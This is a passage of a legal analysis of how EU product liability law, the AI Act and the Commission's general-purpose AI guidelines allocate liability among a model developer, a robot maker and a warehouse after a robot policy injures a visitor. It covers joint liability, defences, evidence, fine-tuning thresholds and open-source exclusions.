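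The public has no particular expectations of a weights file, so a court would have to start from the use for which the developer sold it. The public may expect a model advertised for work alongside people to slow down near them, and may expect less of one sold only for fenced areas. General warnings do not help the developer much, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A model card that tells users to add their own guardrails is therefore only evidence of the intended use.

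When both companies are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, with no American-style threshold for each company's share of the blame. A developer with 45 per cent of the blame may therefore have to pay the whole 400,000 euros, just as one with 60 per cent would. The Directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where neither company can pay.

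Under Article 13(1), a defendant also cannot reduce what it owes the visitor because someone outside the case contributed to the accident. The maker of a defective robot owes the full sum even if a hacker or a careless warehouse operator helped cause the injury. The visitor's own negligence can reduce or eliminate the sum.

The company that pays may then seek recourse from the other liable manufacturers under Article 14. National law determines each company's share. The German bill divides the cost according to the circumstances, mainly how far each company caused the damage. The German government expects this to place the final cost on the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect. Companies may agree on a different division, and the robot maker may agree to waive recourse against a small software supplier, but neither agreement can limit the visitor's claim.

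Many model developers are American. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the visitor can also claim from the importer of the defective product or component, or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the model is a file on an American server, it is uncertain who the importer is, or whether there is one. A robot maker in the EU would therefore often be the easiest company to sue.

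The warehouse is not on the Directive's list of liable businesses, because it neither makes nor supplies the robot. The visitor can sue the warehouse under national law, but usually has to prove that it was careless.

### Which losses count

The Directive covers the visitor's medical costs and lost earnings in full, and compensation for pain if national law provides for it. Personal injury includes psychological harm that a doctor has recognised and certified. The law firm Jones Day's overview, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, notes that the new rules also abolish caps on personal injury liability and a 500-euro threshold for property damage.

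Only people can have losses of their own under the Directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim's bills may take over the victim's claim. Several kinds of loss fall outside it altogether:

- damage to the defective robot itself, including damage that a faulty policy does to the robot it controls
- damage to property used only for work, such as the warehouse's pallets and shelves
- loss of data used for work
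- purely financial losses, such as orders that the warehouse could not fill.

If the arm also breaks the visitor's phone, the visitor can claim compensation for it unless they use it only for work. The developer would owe nothing under these rules if a faulty policy stopped fifty warehouses for a week but hurt no one, though it may still be liable under its contracts.

### Two defences for the developer

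Article 11(1)(f) protects a component maker that can prove that the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design or to instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. For example, the developer can rely on the instructions if the robot maker orders a version of the policy trained only on recordings from empty aisles, the developer follows that order, and the robot then ignores people. It can rely on the product's design if the robot maker fits a force limiter that is too weak for any arm of that size.

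The defence is harder to apply when both companies contributed. In the released-weights version, the developer could argue that a stronger limiter would have prevented the injury, and that the robot's design is therefore to blame. The text does not specify whether a partial contribution is enough. If it were, few component makers would be liable, because a finished machine can almost always have more protection. A better reading is that the developer must show that the design or the instructions, and not its own component, made the robot defective.

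The developer's legal position is stronger if it told robot makers exactly what the policy needs. If its installation instructions require a separate sensor that stops the arm whenever a person comes within reach, and the robot maker leaves the sensor out, the omission would be a fault in the robot's design. The public could reasonably expect the policy and sensor to be safe together, but not the policy alone. A general request to "add guardrails" would help the developer much less.

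This resembles section 5 of the American Restatement, except that the Restatement puts the burden of proof on the visitor. In Europe, a developer that relies on the robot maker's design or instructions has to prove them, and may need records that only the robot maker holds.

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time. According to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew, so a small robot maker cannot use its lack of a safety department as a defence.

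If a robot never slows down when someone approaches, a simple test would reveal the fault, and the defence fails. The case is harder if the policy ignores people only under one kind of flickering light and only after one particular instruction. The developer could argue that no test programme can cover every combination. The visitor could reply that simulation can search millions of combinations, and that developers have long known that policies fail in unfamiliar conditions. The visitor's reply is strong wherever an existing test method would probably have found the fault. The defence should cover only faults that no known method could have found, which excludes those a developer missed by choosing to stop testing after a month.

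The relevant time can also differ between the two companies. A company that keeps control of its product after the sale must take later scientific findings into account. The German government concludes that such a company has to follow new research and correct faults that become discoverable. Suppose researchers publish a test in 2028 that exposes a fault in weights sold in 2027. A robot maker that can still update its robots may lose the defence, while a developer that sold the weights as a file and no longer has access to the robots may keep it.

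Countries may also differ on this defence, because the Directive lets them remove it in certain cases. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The visitor could therefore recover 400,000 euros for an undiscoverable fault in Helsinki, but nothing under these rules in Hamburg.

### Getting the evidence

Article 10 requires the visitor to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but other provisions make this easier. Under Article 9, once the visitor has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the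 court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing.

DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, objected to these disclosure rules in its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It argued that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and forces companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence. Preparing it is a burden, particularly for a small robot maker, but the robot maker would need much of the same documentation to recover money from the developer.

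Disclosure under Article 9 has two gaps that matter for shared models. First, it applies only between the claimant and the defendants, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Other robot makers may have seen the same mistake in their own tests, but the visitor cannot use Article 9 to obtain their results. Second, the article does not give one defendant a right to another's records. A developer that wants to see the robot maker's fine-tuning recordings after an accident should secure that right in its sales contract.

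Article 10 also contains several presumptions, which the defendant may rebut. The court presumes that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example because it lacks the means to keep logs that the law requires
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

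The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An arm that swings into a person standing beside a pallet may also count as one if the robot maker sold the robot for use around people. But this presumption concerns the robot and does not establish whether the weights, the fine-tuning or the limiter caused the malfunction, so it helps the visitor far more against the robot maker than against the developer.

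Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the visitor has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Machine learning is one of the recitals' examples of complex technology, and the visitor does not have to explain how the AI system works.

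Suppose a court knows only that one of the four causes led to the accident, and considers each equally probable. The robot is defective in at least three of the four cases, so the probability that it was defective is at least 75 per cent, which should be enough for the visitor's claim against the robot maker. The probability that the released weights were defective is only 25 per cent, so a claim against the developer should need further evidence that they were.

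Countries may set different thresholds. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. That goes further than the Directive, which expressly states in its recitals that such a reversal is to be avoided. The European Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how much variation is allowed.

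### Which records show what failed

An engineer can usually find the cause by working backwards from the robot's physical contact to the model's weights. This requires records from several parts of the robot, timestamped by synchronised clocks.

| Possible cause | Records needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Every change to the safety settings, with the time and the user's account | The setting at the time of the accident against the robot maker's original |
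| Force limiter | The movement commanded, the movement measured, the contact force and the moment the limiter reacted | The force at which the arm stopped against the force at which it should have |
| Fine-tuning | A digital fingerprint of the weights in use, the camera images, joint readings, instruction and resulting commands, and the fine-tuning recordings | The fine-tuned policy's response to the recorded situation against the released policy's |
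| Released weights | The same records, a copy of the released weights, and test results from other robots | The released policy's response on several bodies against the behaviour its developer described |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in it. It shows which version was running. Without it, the companies could argue for months about whether the robot had installed a later version.

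Randomness and the limits of recordings complicate the two comparisons that involve weights. Some policies start from random numbers each time they generate a movement, so the same images can lead to different commands. The engineer must either know the random numbers used or repeat the test many times and compare how often each policy makes the mistake. A recording also shows only what the cameras saw as the arm moved. A different policy might have moved the arm elsewhere a second earlier and never have reached the same position. After replaying the recording, the engineer therefore also has to run trials on a real robot, with a dummy in place of the visitor.

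The released policy may also be unable to control this robot before fine-tuning, because it has no layers for that body. In that case, the engineer can fine-tune a fresh copy on recordings that include people. If the new copy slows down, the original recordings were probably at fault. If it still doesn't, the released weights are suspect, though there may have been too few new recordings.

The robot maker decides which of these records exist, because it designs the robot's logging system. A developer that sells the policy as a file receives none of them, but one that hosts the policy receives the images and sends back the commands, so it can keep its own record. Although a court cannot order a robot maker to disclose data it never had, the robot maker gains little by recording nothing. The visitor may then find it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, and the robot maker will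 struggle to prove that the developer should pay.

### Whether robots with the same weights form one series

Recital 30 of the Directive allows a court to treat a product as defective without examining it if a claimant has already proved a defect in another product from the same production series. If all robots running the same weights formed one series, proving a defect in one maker's robot would allow a court to treat every other maker's robots in that series as defective too.

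The idea comes from *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Under the ruling, quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a court may treat every product in a "group" or "production series" as defective if the products in it have a potential defect. The judges relied on the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", a passage Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*.

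The argument for a single series is that copies of a weights file are identical, unlike even two pacemakers from the same factory. The judgment also uses the word "group", which is broader than "series" and could cover robots that share the part that decides their movements. The visitor's difficulty in obtaining evidence from other robot makers supports the same conclusion. Without such a rule, each victim would have to prove the same fault again at great expense.

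There are good arguments against it. A production series normally comes from one manufacturer, and the European Court of Justice (2015) spoke of products "of the same model", according to a summary of its press release. Robots from different makers have different bodies, sensors and limiters. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the files are no longer identical when the robots go on sale. A robot maker that trained its policy to slow down near people would be liable for a fault it had already removed, unless it could prove the removal in every case.

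Another obstacle is that the rule covers only certain kinds of product. Recital 30 gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example, and the German government likewise limits the rule to products of which people expect an especially high level of safety. A robot that lifts patients or assists in surgery might qualify. A warehouse robot probably would not, because although it can injure people, as a forklift can, nobody's life depends on its running without interruption.

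The arguments against a single series are stronger for the finished robots than for the weights. Every copy that the developer sold is the same component, so a fault in the file is a fault in all of them, and a visitor can argue this without relying on recital 30. One well-documented case could therefore make later claims against the developer much easier, while each robot maker could still show that its own robot was safe. The most natural example of a series is robots of the same model from one maker, with the same fine-tuned weights.

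A finding about one robot would not automatically win the case for the next claimant. The law firm Michelmores notes that after *Boston Scientific* a claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage. But evidence from other makes of robot can help show that a defect in the weights is likely. Under the recitals, courts should look mainly at similar cases when they decide whether a defect typically causes a certain kind of injury. If the developer withdraws the policy or warns its customers, a court must take that into account, although a recall alone does not create a presumption of a defect.

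### The warehouse accident under the Directive

Suppose the evidence establishes which cause applied, and national law divides the final cost as the German bill does. The sums in the last column are illustrative, because a court would decide the shares from the facts.

| Version | Who owes the visitor 400,000 euros | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Robot maker and developer, jointly | Developer 300,000, robot maker 100,000 |
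| Fine-tuning | Robot maker | Robot maker 400,000 |
| Force limiter | Robot maker, and the limiter's supplier if the limiter itself was defective | Robot maker 400,000, or mostly the supplier |
| Speed limit | Warehouse, and the robot maker if the robot was defective | Warehouse 400,000, or warehouse 300,000 and robot maker 100,000 |

If the fault was in the released weights, the developer has no good defence. The robot's design did not cause the policy to fail to respond to people, and a simple test would have exposed the fault. The developer should bear most of the cost because only it could have corrected the weights for everyone, but the robot maker should bear some because it could also have tested the robot before sale by having someone walk up to it. If the robot maker has only 50,000 euros, the visitor collects that and takes the other 350,000 from the developer, which then pays 50,000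 more than its share and will probably never recover the excess.

If fine-tuning erased the safe behaviour, the developer can show that the policy was sound when sold. The visitor's best reply is that the developer sold the policy for fine-tuning, so it should withstand ordinary fine-tuning. That argument would be persuasive if competing policies stayed safe after the same fine-tuning, or if the developer knew of the problem and didn't disclose it. Otherwise the robot maker pays all the damages. The result could change if the developer did the fine-tuning on its own computers, because the defective policy would then be its own product. The developer would have to prove that the robot maker's instructions caused the defect, and a court would have to decide whether a set of recordings counts as an instruction.

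In the case of the weak force limiter, the developer is not liable, provided that occasional wrong movements are normal for policies of this kind. Publishing the error rate does not by itself excuse the developer, but it helps show that a robot maker had to expect such errors and design for them. If another company supplied the limiter, Article 7 is particularly strict on that company, because a court must consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its purpose. The company could still avoid liability by proving that it built the limiter exactly to the robot maker's specification.

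If the warehouse raised the speed limit, the visitor can sue it for carelessness under national law. The developer owes nothing. The robot maker is liable only if the robot was defective, for instance because any employee could change the limit without a password. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and it is easy to foresee that a busy warehouse will want to move more boxes. If the court finds such a defect, the robot maker owes the visitor the full 400,000 euros, however much the warehouse contributed to the accident. It can then try to recover the warehouse's share under national law, because Article 14 covers recourse only against companies liable under the Directive.

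## Fine-tuning and updates: when the person who changes the model becomes its maker

A policy seldom stays as its developer released it. The robot maker fine-tunes it for a particular body, a warehouse may retrain it on its own boxes, and newer versions replace older ones. European Union law sometimes treats the company that makes such a change as the maker of the result, and it has three tests for deciding when. The Product Liability Directive and the AI Act each define a "substantial modification", and the European Commission has added a test for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and fit into many systems.

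The rules also differ in how they assign responsibility after a change. Under the Directive, an injured person can sue a second manufacturer, and the first stays liable for its own defects. Under the AI Act, a new provider (the company that supplies an AI system or model under its own name) replaces the old one. Under the Commission's test, the company that changes a model takes on duties only for its own changes.

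### The Directive's test

Under Article 4(18) of the Directive, the threshold for substantial modification comes from product safety law, if it sets one. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, defines substantial modification, as Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE.

If no safety rule sets a threshold, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

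A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The robot maker is liable even without this rule, so the rule matters more for later companies, such as a warehouse that retrains a robot it has bought. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, so using the robot in the warehouse's own business probably counts as putting it into service.

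The rule could even apply to the warehouse that raised the speed limit. If the warehouse stayed within a range that the robot maker had assessed, it did not modify the product in this sense. But if it bypassed a lock to exceed that range, it could become a manufacturer, and the visitor would no longer have to prove that the warehouse was careless.

### What an unaffected part of a neural network could be

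Under Article 11(1)(g), a company that becomes a manufacturer in this way is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a workshop that replaces a robot's battery shortly before a joint breaks, but much harder to apply to a company that fine-tunes a neural network, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once and no single weight determines whether the robot notices people.

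One way to see what fine-tuning changed is to compare the original and fine-tuned model files number by number. Suppose the company froze the block that processes images and trained only the layers that produce movements for one robot body. The frozen block still gives the same output for the same image, so if it fails to detect a person, the fault is in a part the company didn't change.

But if the company adjusted every weight slightly, the comparison shows no unaffected part, even if the policy behaves exactly as before. A frozen layer can also look unaffected in the comparison but behave differently, because a changed layer before it gives it different inputs.

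Comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models works better. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose running the original model again to see whether it produces the same harmful output. If it does not do so in a statistically significant number of cases, the modification must be the cause. If it does, the original model's provider is liable, though the company that modified the model may also be liable if it made an existing fault worse.

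Suppose a person approaches the robot 1,000 times under each policy. The released policy fails to slow the robot 50 times and the fine-tuned one 52 times. Chance easily explains the difference, so the fault was almost certainly there before the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned policy fails 200 times instead, the fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of its failures, and the defence should not succeed.

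This stretches the word "part", which normally means a piece of a product, not a tendency in its behaviour. However, the recitals justify the defence as a fair division of risk, and under a purely numerical reading, a company that adjusts all the weights could not use it.

Physical parts can raise the same problem. Retraining the policy does not alter the force limiter, so the defence works if the limiter fails because of a cracked spring. But if the retrained policy moves the arm faster, the retraining may have made a previously adequate limiter too weak.

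The modifier has the burden of proof, so it should keep a copy of the policy it started from. This is simple if it trained only a separate adapter, because removing the adapter's weights restores the earlier policy. The maker of the original robot cannot use this defence.

### The AI Act's test

The AI Act's test for a substantial change applies to high-risk systems, which have to meet the Act's strictest requirements. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets them. Under Article 3(23), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

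Under Article 25(1), a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a company that gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, although it generally has to help the new provider comply. Article 25 does not cover every robot, because Article 2(2) excludes products under certain sector laws. The examples below assume a robot it covers.

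The AI Act distinguishes models from the systems built around them, and a downloaded policy is only a model. A robot maker that installs one in its robot is therefore the provider of a new high-risk system from the start, rather than a company modifying someone else's. Article 3(23), which defines "substantial modification", becomes relevant when someone changes the finished robot.

Because the test depends on the initial assessment, the robot maker can influence the result. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. If the robot maker's assessment covers retraining on new kinds of boxes, a warehouse that retrains within those limits does not become the provider. A narrow assessment could shift responsibility to the warehouse the first time it retrains the robot.

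Hacker and Holweg argue that the Directive should use the AI Act's definition, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. Companies would then not have to analyze the same change separately under each law, but this works only where the AI Act provides a test. For a robot outside the high-risk rules, a court would still have to apply the Machinery Regulation or the Directive's own two conditions.

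### One third of the original training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding and expressly do not apply to liability law.

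The Commission's formula for estimating training computation is:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

In an example with A100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent use. At that rate, one chip performs 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. Suppose a robot maker fine-tunes a policy on eight of these chips for a full day. That comes to 192 chip-hours, or about 10²⁰ operations.

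A model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One third of 10²³ is 3.3 × 10²², or about 62,000 chip-hours. The Commission uses this figure as the threshold if the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, except for models with systemic risk, where it is 100 times higher. The day of fine-tuning uses about 0.3 per cent of the lower threshold, and the eight chips would have to run for more than ten months to reach it.

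Many robot policies may fall outside this test because they produce only motor commands, though the European Commission allows exceptions for unusually versatile models. Even for clearly general-purpose models, the Commission's *General FAQ* states that those who modify them become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

One objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Hacker and Holweg note that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. In the warehouse example, one day of training on recordings from an empty aisle could produce a policy that no longer slows the robot down for people. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but also treat a modifier as a provider if a structured review of the consequences reveals a major new risk.

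The Commission's threshold is easy to check and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. For most models, the duties it triggers concern documentation and copyright, so it was never meant to identify dangerous robots.

The threshold leaves a gap for modifications that fall below it. The law firm Orrick's note *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for documenting the modified model. Hacker and Holweg object that the original provider often will not know about the fine-tuning. A contract can require customers to report their changes, but this helps little when anyone can download the weights anonymously.

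### Four changes to one robot

The three tests can give different answers for the same robot, as the following table shows.

| Change | Directive: substantial modification? | AI Act: substantial modification? | More than one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a new body | Probably not, if the developer planned for it | Not relevant, as the robot maker is the first provider | No |
| Adding a skill the developer warned against | Probably | Yes, if it changes the assessed purpose | No |
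| Continued learning in use | Only if it creates risks that the robot maker did not foresee | No, within limits set in advance | Possibly, for a large fleet |
| Merging a newer release | Depends on the new risks | Depends on the initial assessment | Probably not |

A developer that publishes weights for others to adapt should have foreseen in its risk assessment that the model could be used in new robot bodies, but it may not have foreseen one far heavier than any it considered. Whether it did makes little difference to the visitor, who can sue the robot maker anyway, or to the developer, which remains liable for faults that were already in its weights.

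Suppose the developer and the robot maker both restrict the robot to fenced areas, and the warehouse trains it to hand boxes to people, using far fewer than 62,000 chip-hours. The better reading of the Directive is that an assessment that rules out a use does not cover it, so the warehouse would become a manufacturer. Read literally, the Directive might not treat the change as substantial, because anyone who warns against a use has, in a sense, foreseen it. The warehouse would then benefit from having ignored a warning. The AI Act is clearer, because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

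Some robots could keep adjusting their weights after they are sold. Under the Directive's recitals, such learning can be a substantial modification, and a manufacturer that designed the product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. So the robot maker remains the manufacturer, but a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. Under the AI Act, learning within limits that the provider set and documented in advance is not a substantial modification.

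The computing test could produce the opposite result. If 1,000 robots each contribute one A100 chip-hour of training a day to a shared policy, they reach 62,000 chip-hours in about two months. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications are added together, and advises companies to keep track of them. If they are, the robot maker could become the provider of a general-purpose model because of harmless learning that is not substantial under either of the other tests.

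A robot maker can combine its fine-tuned weights with a newer version of the shared policy, for example by averaging the two sets of weights, with almost no training. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's method includes the computation that went into any weights a company merges. If that rule applied here, all the training behind the new release would count toward the robot maker's total, which could easily exceed the one-third threshold. But for other models, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, so the better reading is that the merge counts as almost no computation.

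The other two tests depend on what the robot maker planned and on what the new version does. Schnurr describes a hospital where a routine update to one AI system leaves other systems that rely on its output working with inputs outside the range they were tested for. Similarly, a merged policy that plans quicker robot movements could overwhelm a force limiter that nobody has changed.

### Staying in control after the sale

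A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control. This includes software and updates, a related service such as a hosted policy, a substantial modification, and a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it is merely able to supply updates.

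The Directive does not require anyone to supply updates. But a manufacturer that can supply them may be liable if it does not, particularly when the robot needs them to fix a security weakness. It is not liable on this ground if the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied.

Compare a developer that sells its weights as a file and then withdraws with one that hosts the policy and keeps improving it.

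| What happens later | Developer that withdraws | Developer that hosts |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the original weights injures someone | Liable | Liable, but could have corrected the fault for every connected robot |
| An update introduces a fault | Supplies no updates | Liable |
| Attackers find a new security weakness | Liable only if the weights were already defective when sold | Liable if it fails to supply a necessary fix |
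| A robot maker's fine-tuning erases safe behaviour | Not liable if the weights were sound | May be liable if the fine-tuning took place on its computers |

Many developers fall between these two. They publish a file, have no connection to the robots that use it, and occasionally upload a corrected version. Such a developer can supply updates in a literal sense, but does not control what the robots run, because a robot maker has to find the new file, repeat its fine-tuning and install the result. A court should distinguish this from a system in which robots download new versions automatically.

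Read literally, Article 4(5) could also make the developer of an open model responsible for faults that fine-tuners introduce. Under that article, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open licence lets everyone modify the weights. The fine-tuners would then not become manufacturers under Article 8(2), because that rule covers only changes outside the original manufacturer's control.

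That reading goes too far, because a general permission to change the weights does not show that the developer approved any particular change. Under the recitals, merely making it possible to install a component is not consent. That rule does not mention modifications, but similar reasoning should apply. No court has ruled on this, because the new rules do not yet apply to any product.

The Directive therefore gives developers a reason to give up control of their models after release. Suppose faults in the released weights would cause injuries worth 2 million euros, and faults that arise later would cause another 3 million. A developer that gives up control pays the first 2 million, and other companies or the victims bear the rest. Suppose that hosting the policy and correcting it regularly would halve both amounts, to 1 million and 1.5 million. A developer that did this would pay for both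 kinds of fault, so its bill would rise from 2 million to 2.5 million.

The incentive reverses if hosting is very good at removing the original faults. If it reduced the first amount to 250,000 euros, the developer would pay 1.75 million and save money by staying in control. Hosting also brings in fees and keeps the weights secret, which may matter more to a developer than its liability. Physical Intelligence published earlier models as files but chose a hosted service for its newest ones.

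## What free release and licence disclaimers excuse

A developer that gives its policy away can defend against a claim by arguing that product liability law does not cover software released for free, or that its licence rules out claims. The first argument, if it succeeds, protects the developer even against an injured visitor, while the licence protects it only against someone who accepted its terms, such as the robot maker.

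Model publishers often just declare that users are responsible. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined how publishers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face refer to the AI Act, found that these statements are often only a couple of sentences long and focus on who must comply, with little on how. Such a declaration has legal force only if one of the two arguments supports it.

### The European exclusion for open-source software

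Article 2(2) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, on the grounds that liability could hamper research and innovation. Under the recitals, free and open-source software has openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it.

Under Article 4(7), a company can supply a product commercially even if it charges nothing, so releasing a model for free does not by itself excuse the developer. The recitals give the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. Uploading open-source software to a public repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation normally isn't either. Supply becomes commercial if the developer asks for a price, or for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving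 the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Under recital 15, a manufacturer that puts excluded software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software, but the software's developer is not. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, the Directive applies fully to open-weight models integrated into revenue-generating products. That is correct for the company that sells the product, but another company's sale does not make the original developer liable.

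### Three developers that charge nothing

No court has yet applied the exclusion to a university lab, a chip company or a start-up that publishes a policy for free. One guide is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for digital products and also applies only to commercial supply. The EU adopted it on the same day as the Directive, and its recitals list several signs of commercial activity.

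| Sign of commercial activity | Example for a robot policy |
|---|---|
| A price for the software | The developer charges a fee for each robot |
| Technical support priced above its actual cost | Support that costs the developer 80,000 euros a year brings in 200,000 |
| A software platform through which the developer sells other services | The free policy connects robots to a paid hosting service |
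| Personal data as a condition of use, except for security, compatibility or interoperability | Robot makers must send back video of warehouse staff to train the next model |
| Donations that exceed the developer's costs, if it intends to make a profit | Sponsors pay far more than the policy cost to develop and supply |

The easiest case is the university lab that trains a policy with a research grant and uploads the weights along with a paper. Its release is almost certainly non-commercial under both laws. Funding doesn't affect that status under the Cyber Resilience Act, so even money from a robot manufacturer should not matter. The release could become commercial if the university also sold the same weights, at least for the customers who paid.

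The chip company hopes that robot makers will buy its computers to run the policy. Its best argument that the release was not commercial is that anyone may download the weights without buying anything. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act give this some support. They treat an open-source component meant for other manufacturers' products as commercial only if its original manufacturer monetises it, and selling a chip does not obviously monetise a model. The visitor can reply that companies often give products away for business reasons, which is why the Directive covers free supply.

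The visitor should usually win this argument, particularly if the company tunes the policy to its own chips and advertises the two together. Training a policy on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings is expensive, and a company that sells hardware presumably does it to sell more hardware. The visitor's case would be weaker for a small model that a few of the company's researchers published with a paper.

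The start-up publishes its policy and sells support at a profit. The Directive's recitals mention only prices and personal data, so the start-up could argue that support is a separate, optional service. But the free downloads bring in paying customers, and under the Cyber Resilience Act profitable support is a sign of commercial supply. Physical Intelligence raises a similar question, because it publishes older policies and offers its newest ones through a hosted service.

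The outcome is less clear if the robot maker downloaded the start-up's weights but never bought support. A court could treat the release as commercial for everyone or only for paying customers. Treating it as commercial for everyone seems better, because otherwise the visitor's rights would depend on whether the robot maker had bought support.

The Cyber Resilience Act also has a middle category, "stewards", for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but do not monetise it. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. The Directive has no such category, so a developer is either liable under it as a manufacturer or not liable at all.

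### Whether published weights are open source

The exclusion covers only free and open-source software, and it is doubtful whether a file of weights qualifies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that weights are not source code, because training produces them from data, and that the open-source community has not agreed whether its standard licences can govern them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) describes this definition as requiring developers to release the weights, the training and evaluation code and, when possible, the training data. Most models under popular open-source licences are therefore only open-weight.

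Under a strict reading of the Directive, a developer that keeps its training code private has not openly shared its source code, because nobody can fully study a policy without knowing how its developer made it. Under a looser reading, sharing the weights is enough, because robot makers can run, copy and fine-tune them, and rarely want to repeat the original training. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Most well-known open-weight models would not qualify under a strict reading, while some risky models could escape scrutiny under a loose one.

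Licences that restrict how people may use a model conflict with the freedom to run software for any purpose. The licence of BLOOM, an open language model, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. If a developer banned the use of its robot-control model around children, the ban would conflict with that freedom too, even though it would make accidents less likely.

The Directive's liability rules depend on commercial supply, whether or not the software is open source. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. A university lab that releases a model under a restrictive licence can therefore still avoid liability, but it has to prove that the release was non-commercial. It cannot rely on the recitals on public repositories and non-profit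 organisations, which refer only to open-source software. A chip company gains nothing from calling its model open source if it released the model as part of its business.

### What the robot maker can still recover

Where the exclusion applies, the robot maker is the only manufacturer liable for a defect in the weights. It owes the visitor the full 400,000 euros even if it could not have found the fault itself, unless nobody could have. It cannot recover any of this money from the developer under Article 14, which covers only companies liable under the Directive.

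The robot maker can still sue under national law, claiming that the developer broke a contract or was careless, but a court may expect little from a developer who charged nothing. In Germany, a person who makes a gift is generally liable only for intent and gross negligence, although lawyers disagree about whether an open-source licence counts as a gift. The robot maker also accepted the licence, so the disclaimers in it apply.

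The visitor has a better chance against the developer under national law, because Article 2(4) preserves claims that do not depend on a defect. The visitor would have to prove that the developer was careless, without help from the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions. This claim matters most if the robot maker cannot pay damages, because the developer may then be the only party with both the money to pay and a connection to the fault.

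### Choi's argument against immunity for gifts

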